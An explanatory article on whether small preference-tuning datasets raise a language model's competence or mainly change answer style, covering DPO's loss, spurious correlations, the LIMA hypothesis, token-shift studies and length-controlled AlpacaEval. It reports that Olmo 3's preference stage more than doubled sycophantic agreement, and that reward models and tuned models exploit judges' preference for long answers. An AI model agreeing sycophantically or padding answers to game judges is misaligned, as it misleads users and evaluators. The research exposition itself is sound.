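# Do small preference datasets change what a model can do, or only how it answers?

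## What does a small preference dataset train, and what would count as greater competence?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model in stages. The first and largest, pretraining, adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of web pages, books and code. This gives the model broad knowledge and some skill at reasoning, but it doesn't make the model reliably answer questions. If the text asks for the capital of Peru, a model that has only been pretrained may well continue with more quiz questions.

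Later stages, called post-training, turn this network into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt with one answer, and train the network to reproduce the answers. In preference tuning, they collect preference pairs, each a prompt with two answers, the better labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels come from human annotators, a second language model acting as judge, or votes in online forums.

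Scores often rise after preference tuning, sometimes after only a few thousand pairs, but it is harder to tell what has changed. The tuned model may solve more problems or make better use of a document or image it is given, or it may just write longer answers with more headings, which judges tend to like. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, best known from the LIMA experiment with 1,000 demonstrations, pretraining supplies nearly all knowledge and ability, and later tuning mainly selects the format of the answers.

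A small preference dataset has about 1,000 to 10,000 pairs. Full training pipelines use far more data. The SFT mixture for two of the open OLMo 2 models held 939,344 prompts, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The preference stage of their successor, Olmo 3, used about 260,000 pairs, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

### From a comparison to a loss

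To learn from comparisons, a computer needs a formula that links them to numbers. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Their model gives each answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and makes the chance that one answer beats another depend on the two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

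Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances. Real labellers may not choose according to hidden scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that, even then, training recovers the Bradley–Terry model closest to the data by a standard information measure.

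In the older way of using such comparisons, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the scores. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

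Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with a known result about the problem that PPO tries to solve. If r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives answer y the probability

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term, Z(x), depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another. The Bradley–Terry model needs only that difference. A language model's own probabilities can therefore take the place of the reward model, and the loss for one preference pair is

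loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)))

In this formula, x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives to the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. π₀(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen copy, normally of the model after SFT. "log" is the natural logarithm. β is positive, commonly around 0.1, and a larger β holds the model closer to the frozen copy. The expression inside σ is the margin. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

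Before the first update, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms and the margin are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that after some updates the chosen answer's log-ratio has risen to 2, making that answer about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected answer's has fallen to −3, making it about a twentieth as probable. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss has fallen to −log 0.622, or about 0.474. The weight on the pair's update, 1 − σ(margin), has also fallen from 0.5 to 0.378, so the pair now changes the parameters less.

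The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the chosen answer's log-ratio had fallen by 1 and the rejected one's by 6, the margin would again be 0.5 and the loss 0.474, even though the chosen answer would be less likely than at the start.

The formula also has no term for why an answer won. Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 400. A common mistake is to subtract the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 5 from 999 without adding back the multiples of both, which gives 301. In one preference pair, the chosen solution might end in 400 and an equally long rejected one in 301. In another, both solutions might be correct, with the chosen one twice as long and full of headings. If the log-ratios move by +2 and −3 in both pairs, the loss is 0.474 for each.

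*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) writes this out for a simplified model whose preferences are a weighted sum of features. The margin splits into a core part, from features that make an answer better, and a spurious part, from features that merely accompany better answers in the training data. The loss is the same whether a margin of 0.5 is all core, all spurious or any mixture of the two.

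Reward models have the same problem, since they learn from the same comparisons with the same kind of loss. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* lists wordiness and an agreeable tone among the shortcuts they exploit. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which the reward changes with an answer's length while the quality of the solution stays the same.

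### What a few thousand labels leave open

Most real pairs mix everything together: the chosen solution is correct, and also longer, and also worded differently. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, who tuned an image-reading model on about 1,400 human corrections, split the difference Y between a preferred and an inferior answer into three parts:

Y = Yp + Ys + Yn

Yp is the truly preferred behaviour, such as being accurate or helpful. Ys is a shallow bias that correlates with the labels but isn't what the annotators were judging, such as using certain words more often. Yn is random variation in how the same thing is worded.

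Random differences in wording have no consistent direction, so they average out over enough pairs, but a small dataset has too few. A correlated bias does not average out, because each new pair from the same source carries it too. The labels provide little information for separating these effects. Each label is one bit, so 5,000 labels total 625 bytes, although the answers themselves contain far more text.

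A preference dataset can separate two features, such as correctness and length, only through pairs in which they favour opposite answers, for example when the correct answer is the shorter one. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) calculate how common such pairs are. If the differences in the two features follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in which they favour opposite answers is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π. This share is half when the features are uncorrelated, but about 14% at a correlation of 0.9, or some 720 pairs in a dataset of 5,000. Noisy labels among those few pairs then make the two features harder to tell apart.

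Their experiment used 15,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each answer separately for truthfulness and for how well it follows instructions. They defined the better answer by a fixed mixture of the two scores, trained reward models on the resulting labels, and varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data. Raising that correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered accuracy only from 69.3% to 67.6% on test pairs like the training pairs, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs in which the correlation was negative. Both qualities are desirable, so the experiment tests how well reward models tell features apart, not whether they favor long answers. It still shows that a test drawn from the same source as the training data would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

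A more direct case, and one at the right scale, comes from Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They used DPO, with β at 0.1, to tune Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 5,000 pairs of invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and suitable amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, building age, lobby size and the number of employees did not, but in the training pairs they had a 0.99 correlation with quality. On new pairs of the same kind, the model picked the better hotel 92% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers removed the link between the irrelevant features and quality, and to 64% when they reversed it.

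A model that had learned only what makes a hotel good would have scored about the same on all three tests. A model that had learned only the irrelevant features would have scored near 50% without the link and close to zero with the link reversed. The tuned model had evidently learned some of both, but its 92% score didn't show how much of each.

More pairs of the same kind would probably not have helped. In a separate test with a small network that was not a language model, Moya and colleagues increased the number of pairs from 2,000 to 128,000, and accuracy under reversed correlations stayed at about 25%. Adding "ties" did help. These were pairs in which the two hotels were about equally good but differed sharply in the irrelevant features, with the winner chosen at random. With ties as 30% of the training data, the language model's accuracy under reversal rose from 64% to 87%, while its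 score on ordinary pairs stayed at 92%. The tie-trained model saw more data overall, but the same number of ties with little contrast in the irrelevant features raised accuracy under reversal only to 77%, so the contrast itself accounted for part of the gain.

The setting is artificial, and a correlation of 0.99 is much stronger than one would expect between, say, length and correctness in ordinary data. The proofs behind the experiment also assume that training makes only modest changes to the weights on a fixed set of features. A post on the paper, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, calls that picture wrong but useful. It also conjectures that the easiest way for light post-training to lower the loss may be to reweight features the model already represents, rather than change the model more deeply. This conjecture is especially relevant to small datasets. Readers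 of the post pointed out that, in practice, someone still has to know which answers are equally good, and its authors accept this difficulty.

Production data can bundle features just as tightly. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a method called delta learning, which assumes that a pair's value lies mainly in the difference between its two answers and much less in the quality of each answer. For 125,000 of the pairs, Olmo 3's developers took the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. The two answers plausibly differ in reasoning, which the developers used preference tuning to improve, but they also differ in every other way that a large model's answers differ from a small one's. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic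 agreement (going along with a user's mistaken or unsupported view) more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

Preference pairs may still teach correctness, since the core part of the margin also grows if right answers win consistently. But neither a falling loss nor a high score on similar pairs is evidence of which part grew.

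### Four things that can happen to one mathematics question

Competence here means how reliably a model solves new problems correctly, measured by checks that ignore presentation. Answer style covers length, layout, tone and anything else that can change without affecting correctness. Suppose a developer tests a model on the question about numbers below 1,000, asking it 100 times before preference tuning and 100 times after. The figures that follow are invented.

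The model may have gained a new ability. Before tuning, it never reached 400 by a sound method, no matter how often the developer asked or what hints the prompt contained. After tuning, it does so 85 times in 100, and it does as well on new problems of the same type.

Tuning may instead make the model use an existing ability more reliably. Before tuning, 30 of the 100 solutions were correct, and most of the rest stopped at 301. After tuning, 85 were correct. The model could already add back the double-counted numbers, and tuning made this its usual method. This is called elicitation. It counts as greater competence by the definition above, since the user gets more right answers, but the model has gained no new knowledge. Some researchers would call the change superficial, and a few have proposed formal definitions of that word.

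A third possibility is that the model's style changes but its competence does not. It gives 30 correct answers both before and after training, but every solution now opens by restating the problem, proceeds in numbered steps and puts the result in bold. Many readers would find these answers better, and for some purposes they are, because numbered steps make an error easier to find.

Finally, better style can hide a drop in accuracy. Correct solutions fall from 30 to 15 while the layout improves as just described, and a judge who does not check the arithmetic prefers the tuned model.

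Something like this has happened in practice. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to tune Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 34,269 preference pairs from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, well above the small range. The model's average on instruction-following tests, most of which use an LLM judge (a language model that decides which of two answers is better), rose from 44.2 to 50.7. Its average on coding tests, where a program either passes or fails, fell from 45.1 to 37.7. Its reasoning average rose a little, from 47.8 to 50.4, so the model did not get worse at everything, and it is unclear from the scores why its coding did. But a developer who had looked only at the instruction-following average would have seen a clear improvement.

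### Tests that separate the four

No single test distinguishes all four cases. For example, scoring answers against a key will reveal when only their style has changed, but a model would get the same score, say 85 out of 100, whether it gained a new ability or made better use of an old one. Researchers therefore draw on six kinds of evidence.

- Answer-key accuracy compares the final answer with a known right one and ignores the prose around it. It can show whether correctness rose or fell, but not where a gain came from, and a change of format can distort it if the marking program fails to find the answer.

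- A length-matched comparison has a judge compare answers of similar length, or estimates statistically what the win rate (the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a given model) would be if the lengths were equal. This can show how much of a preference survives without the extra words. It leaves layout and a confident tone in place, and the judge may still not check the arithmetic.

- Removal of part of the input tests grounding, the dependence of an answer on the evidence supplied. For an image-reading model the missing part may be the picture; in the running example it could be the words "nor 5", which changes the right answer to 500. A model that goes on answering 400 was not working from the question. A model whose answer does change has used the words, though not necessarily correctly.

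- Reproduction by prompting gives the untuned model better instructions or a few worked examples. If it then matches the tuned model, the ability was there before tuning. If it falls short, the ability may have been missing, or nobody may have found the right prompt.

- Repeated sampling measures pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that is right 30% of the time has a pass@10 of about 97% if the samples are independent, so a jump from 30% to 85% on single answers nearly vanishes at ten. That pattern points to elicitation. Repeated failure is weaker evidence, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and with short numerical answers an occasional success may be luck.

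- Inspection of internals compares the network's parameters and its activations (the intermediate values it computes) before and after tuning. It can show how large the change is, where in the network it sits and whether the untuned model already represented something useful. It cannot show that the answers got better, which takes one of the behavioural tests above.

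## Where does the idea that alignment only teaches style come from?

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, using "alignment" to mean post-training. They reasoned that if a model learns nearly everything in pretraining, a small set of examples should be enough to turn it into an assistant, and they tested this with 1,000 examples.

### A thousand demonstrations

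The LIMA dataset contains demonstrations but no preference pairs, and totals about 750,000 tokens. The researchers took 400 of the demonstrations from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in one consistent style. They kept only Stack Exchange answers that were highly rated, had at least 1,200 characters and didn't use the first person.

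They then trained LLaMA 65B, a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters, on these examples and gave the resulting model, LIMA, 300 new prompts. Crowd workers compared each of its answers with another model's and marked one as better, or neither. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA's answer was rated as good or better in 58% of cases against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also beat a version of Alpaca made by training the same LLaMA 65B on 52,000 demonstrations.

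Zhou and colleagues tested which features of the data mattered by tuning a smaller LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on several sets of Stack Exchange and wikiHow answers. ChatGPT graded the tuned models' responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 training examples each, the model tuned on Stack Exchange scored higher than the one tuned on wikiHow. Stack Exchange prompts are more varied, since wikiHow's are all "how to" questions, but the two sources differ in other ways too. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the score by 0.5 points. Using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples made no difference.

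The 0.5-point gain is hard to attribute to quality alone, because the filter selected for length and tone as well as votes. ChatGPT's grading instructions also reserved the top grade for answers organized with devices such as headings, bullet points or numbered lists, while a grade of 5 was for a very helpful but poorly organized answer. Some of the gain may therefore have come from layout.

LIMA had been trained only on single exchanges, and it often failed to keep track of longer conversations. Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training set, retrained the model and held ten conversations with each version. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so they concluded that the model already had the ability.

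### From "judges liked it" to "it was already there"

Laid out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. After 1,000 demonstrations, the model answers a wide range of new prompts well.
2. The demonstrations are too few to contain the knowledge and skill behind those answers.
3. So the model acquired that knowledge and skill in pretraining.
4. So alignment in general mainly teaches format.

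Step 2 is hard to dispute. LIMA could write a recipe for shakshuka and a stand-up routine about a Californian power company, but it did not learn about either subject from the thousand forum answers, how-to articles and stories used to fine-tune it.

Step 1 depends on what "well" means. The judges chose which responses to open-ended prompts they preferred, and nobody scored them against a key. In one of the paper's sample conversations, a reply from the 1,000-example model mentions Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon, but a few replies later Buzz Aldrin steps out first and Armstrong follows. The model could produce the correct fact, but not reliably. A preference judgment can easily miss such a mistake, which a measure of competence should catch.

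The human study also had no untuned LLaMA among its five comparison models, so it could show that LIMA was competitive with other assistants, but not how much tuning had changed its accuracy. Other researchers later retrained models on the LIMA data and tested their accuracy.

Step 4 goes furthest beyond the evidence. A pleasing assistant can be produced with 1,000 demonstrations, but other training, such as on preference pairs that rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, could still add more than format. Competence may not stay the same either, since elicitation alone can raise it. It is unclear whether elicitation counts as teaching a format, because the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to fill this gap.

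### Impressed raters, flat test scores

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), a second study from the spring of 2023, did check whether answers were right. At the time, many developers were tuning open models on ChatGPT's output, and some said their models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters this way, using nearly 90,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers. Like LIMA's training data, these were demonstrations, but there were far more of them.

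About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, and rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal or better. But on standard tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than the untuned models, and sometimes worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the untuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20, the imitation model 15 and ChatGPT 31.

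The researchers then measured how closely the imitations matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time. The most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time, almost as often as a second sample from ChatGPT (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example from the paper, the imitation's answer to a technical question about reinforcement learning has the same opening, list and closing summary as ChatGPT's, but its content is wrong throughout.

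This is the clearest early case of models picking up a style without becoming more accurate. An answer on Natural Questions counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one, so a model that has learned to chat can lose marks for facts it knows. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the falling scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests, so the drop from 20 to 15 may overstate any loss of knowledge. Still, if the imitation models had really come close to ChatGPT, they should have improved on at least one of the tests.

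Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and tuned LLaMA on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20 to 27, which closed more than half of the gap to ChatGPT. The model may have learned new facts, become better at retrieving old ones, or just learned to answer in a few words. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that tuning can raise a score for correct answers when the training data resemble the test. The researchers still favored the view that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, partly because a larger pretrained model helped far more than extra imitation data.

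### Counting the tokens that change

Both studies judged finished answers. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in individual token choices. They had a tuned model write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the untuned model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. They called a position unshifted if the untuned model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

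When Llama-2-7B was compared with its chat version on 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and at 92.2% the chosen token was among the untuned model's top three. Two other pairs of models gave similar results, with 5% to 8% of positions shifted. The shifted tokens were often words like "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of apologies and refusals. Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted, and the tuned and untuned models' predictions became more similar as an answer went on. Unlike LIMA, this comparison covers preference training, but Llama-2-Chat's reinforcement learning used a large set of human preferences, not a small one.

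Lin and colleagues took the result as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But their method tests how the untuned model would continue a good answer that the tuned model has begun, not whether it would have reached that answer alone. Changing a few tokens can also change the substance of an answer. Two solutions to the counting problem from the previous section could agree word for word until one adds back the numbers divisible by both 2 and 5, and the other stops at 301. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare the situation to chess. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but it could still be very hard to work out which of its remaining moves to change, and how.

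The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba tested this in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) by comparing the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B with a version tuned by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems correctly. The untuned model wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition, but the tuned model chose the next token wherever the two models' predictions differed sharply. These substitutions changed fewer than 4% of tokens, or about 38 per solution, and raised accuracy from about 8% to 25%, the tuned model's own level. In the reverse experiment, substituting about 29 tokens per solution from the untuned model was enough to erase the gain. Many of the substituted words looked interchangeable with the originals to a human reader.

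So changing a few percent of tokens can produce an entire gain in accuracy. The same experiment also gives the hypothesis some support. At those positions, more than 90% of the trained model's top-ranked tokens were already among the untuned model's top three, which looks more like training drawing out an existing ability than adding a new one.

Later counts are further evidence that the number of shifted tokens is a poor guide to how deeply training has changed a model. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' method to a model after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data. It found 78.9% of positions unshifted and 5.5% shifted, almost the same split as for chat tuning, and many of the shifted words again concerned formatting or description. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewards correct answers, tends to shift even fewer tokens. In examples from *Does Math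 Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), it shifted about 15 tokens in an answer, while supervised tuning shifted hundreds.

### How far a prompt can go

If the untuned model already has what it needs, a suitable prompt should bring it out without training. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) had shown that an untuned model will follow chat instructions when its prompt includes similar examples retrieved from a dataset. Lin and colleagues found that a fixed prompt works better. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three sample exchanges, and is 1,011 tokens long. The sample answers open warmly, list their points where that suits the question, and end with a short summary.

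GPT models graded the answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with URIAL, while the chat version averaged 4.47. With stronger pretrained models, the prompt did better than the developers' own tuning, scoring 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral-7B and 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama-2-70B. The tuned Mistral once denied that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the prompted one correctly said the new name was Meta.

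The prompt demonstrates tone and organization, which count toward the grades along with substance. Lin and colleagues wrote that URIAL may not be able to replace tuning for coding, mathematics or agents that act on a user's behalf.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models, including an untuned GPT-4. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

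| Pretrained model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: tuned version | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than tuning on the first turn only with the first two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested in some form. It scored lower in every other comparison, especially on the second turn, partly because its prompt contained no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the prompt's examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though the tuned version still scored 7.73. First-turn scores rose with more examples but leveled off after 10 to 30. A better prompt might close the remaining gap, so these results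 don't prove that the untuned models lacked the ability.

Some of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalized repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. An untuned model often goes wrong because it occasionally samples an improbable token and then continues from it. Tuned models kept their scores under nearly all settings, so tuning made them more reliable even if it added no knowledge.

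Prompting and tuning also scored similarly when both used the same demonstrations. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, first-turn scores were almost identical up to about 50 examples, after which only tuning kept improving. On Llama-3.1-8B, tuning needed at least 2,000 examples to match a prompt containing 20 or 30.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested how closely a prompted model can reproduce a tuned model's answers. They measured the overlap in vocabulary on open-ended questions, including some from LIMA. With their best prompts, the untuned Llama-2-7B's answers overlapped with the chat version's by 0.33, compared with 0.34 between two answers from the chat version itself. But those prompts contained a summary of the answer the model was supposed to match. The result therefore shows that the untuned model could write such an answer once it had the gist,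 but not that it would have come up with the content on its own.

Lake and colleagues also found that one long answer from the chat model tended to cover useful points that the untuned model spread across several answers. A reader gets more information from the long answer, so "only style" understates the change, even if every point was available before tuning. The study used models of up to 7 billion parameters and did not test accuracy.

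### Learning to follow instructions from answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues tested how much of the usual training signal a model needs to follow instructions. They trained Llama-2-7B on only the answers from LIMA's 1,030 examples, which include 30 dialogues, without the prompts. An LLM judge still preferred this model to one trained on the complete examples 43.3% of the time, after adjustment for length, compared with 2.4% for the untuned model.

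The link must therefore have come from pretraining, and a second measurement supports this. The researchers gave each model an instruction and compared the probabilities it assigned to the real answer and to an answer to some other instruction. Untuned Llama-2-7B gave the real answer the higher probability in 80.4% of cases and the LIMA-tuned version did so in 77.4%, so tuning had not improved the matching. The untuned model lacked a tendency to produce assistant-like answers, giving too little probability to all of them, whether or not they fit the instruction. Zhao and colleagues had seen something similar in prompts, where three sample answers without their questions worked about as well as the complete exchanges.

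Even the style of the training answers mattered little. Llama-2-7B trained on 571 poems won 22.9% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model, and the same model trained on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems won 23.7%. Both versions wrote ordinary prose when asked ordinary questions, although the mathematics version often ended with the answer marker from its training data. Training on chess games failed, and that version replied to almost everything with chess moves.

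Finally, Hewitt and colleagues dropped training and adjusted the untuned model's probabilities with three handwritten rules. The first made the model more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, the second discouraged repeated words, and the third raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular tokens throughout. With these rules, the model won 24.4% of the time. The rules contain no facts or skills, so this result is strong evidence that a very simple change can turn a text predictor into something that answers questions. Of the three answers the paper prints, however, the researchers considered only one to be good, which was about the rules of kickball.

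Training on answers alone did just as well when the researchers repeated the experiments with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instructions and answers in its pretraining data. The win rate was 43.7%. This makes it less likely that the Llama-2 result came from seeing such data during pretraining, as many newer models do. But an LLM judged all of these comparisons, and a model can follow an instruction and still get the answer wrong.

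## Can an evaluation separate better answers from longer ones?

Hewitt and colleagues adjusted their win rates for length because LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, whether or not the extra text helps. Without an adjustment, a model can rise in the rankings after preference tuning just by writing more. The usual way to adjust for length comes from AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions.

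### 805 prompts and one judge

AlpacaEval has a fixed set of 805 instructions, which its designers chose to resemble what people typed into a public demo of the Alpaca model. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. Without an answer key, it reads the instruction and the two answers, in random order, and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities. A model scores 50% if the judge rates its answers exactly as good as the baseline's.

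In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much a request for more or fewer words could change a model's win rate. They asked GPT-4 Turbo either to be as concise as it could without leaving out necessary information or to give as much detail as possible, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Its concise answers won 22.9% of the time and its detailed answers 64.3%. Claude 2.1 rose from 15.7% to 24.4% when asked for detail, well ahead of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 15.8% without such a request.

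AlpacaEval's designers knew that its automatic judge favored long answers, but they didn't correct for this because the human raters in their data had a similar preference. When the test later became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to exploit the bias, and an automatic judge is probably easier to exploit than a person.

### Estimating the verdict at equal length

Dubois and colleagues correct for length by estimating what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They can't observe this directly, so they fit a formula that predicts the judge's verdicts and then set the length difference in it to zero.

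The formula is a logistic regression, which adds several terms and turns the sum into a probability with σ, the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, it reads

P(m beats b on x) = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

The first term, θₘ − θ_b, is the model term, which measures m's general advantage over b. In the second, the length term, d is how much longer m's answer is than b's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is a coefficient for how strongly length affects the verdict. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. It gives 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 for two, so each further increase in length has less effect. In the third term, γₓ measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty matters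 for this pair of models. This term accounts for some of the variation between prompts, which makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues estimated the 805 difficulties once, from the results of all the models then on the leaderboard, and kept them fixed. For each new model, they fit only a model term, a length coefficient and a sensitivity to difficulty, so adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores.

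If the two answers are equally long, d is 0, tanh(0) is 0 and the length term vanishes. The length-controlled win rate is what remains, averaged over the instructions:

100 × average over x of σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

The result still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if m scores 60% against b, then b scores 40% against m.

Suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8, the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the instruction term is 0. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or 0.61, and the model's chance of winning is σ(0.2 + 0.61), or 69%. Without the length term, the chance is σ(0.2), or 55%, so most of the model's lead over 50% came from length. If the model term were −0.2 instead, the chance would be 60% before the correction and 45% after it, so the correction can also change which model is ahead.

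### What the correction changes

Dubois and colleagues used the new score to repeat the comparison of concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All figures are percentage win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| Model | Raw: ordinary | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Controlled: ordinary | Controlled: concise | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 22.9 | 64.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
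| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 19.3 | 15.8 | 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrinks from 41 percentage points to under 10, and Mixtral's almost disappears. The other three improve less. GPT-4's range falls only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5's grows slightly. The paper's summary measure, the standard deviation relative to a model's score, falls from 25% to 10%, but for these three models it falls mostly because their scores went up. Some of the remaining difference may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be brief may leave out something useful.

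The correction had a large effect on preference-tuned models. A Mistral model that Snorkel had tuned with DPO had a raw win rate of 34.9%, more than twice that of the June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long. After the correction, their win rates were nearly equal, at 30.0% for the Mistral model and 30.2% for GPT-4. The biggest falls in rank were among open models tuned on human or AI preferences, which fits the suspicion that some of them had been rewarded for length.

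To check the new score, Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation was 0.94 with the old score and 0.98 with the new one, an improvement that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favor long answers, so the correlation most likely rose because the automatic judge favored them more strongly, or because developers had found it easier to tune their models to the judge than to the voters.

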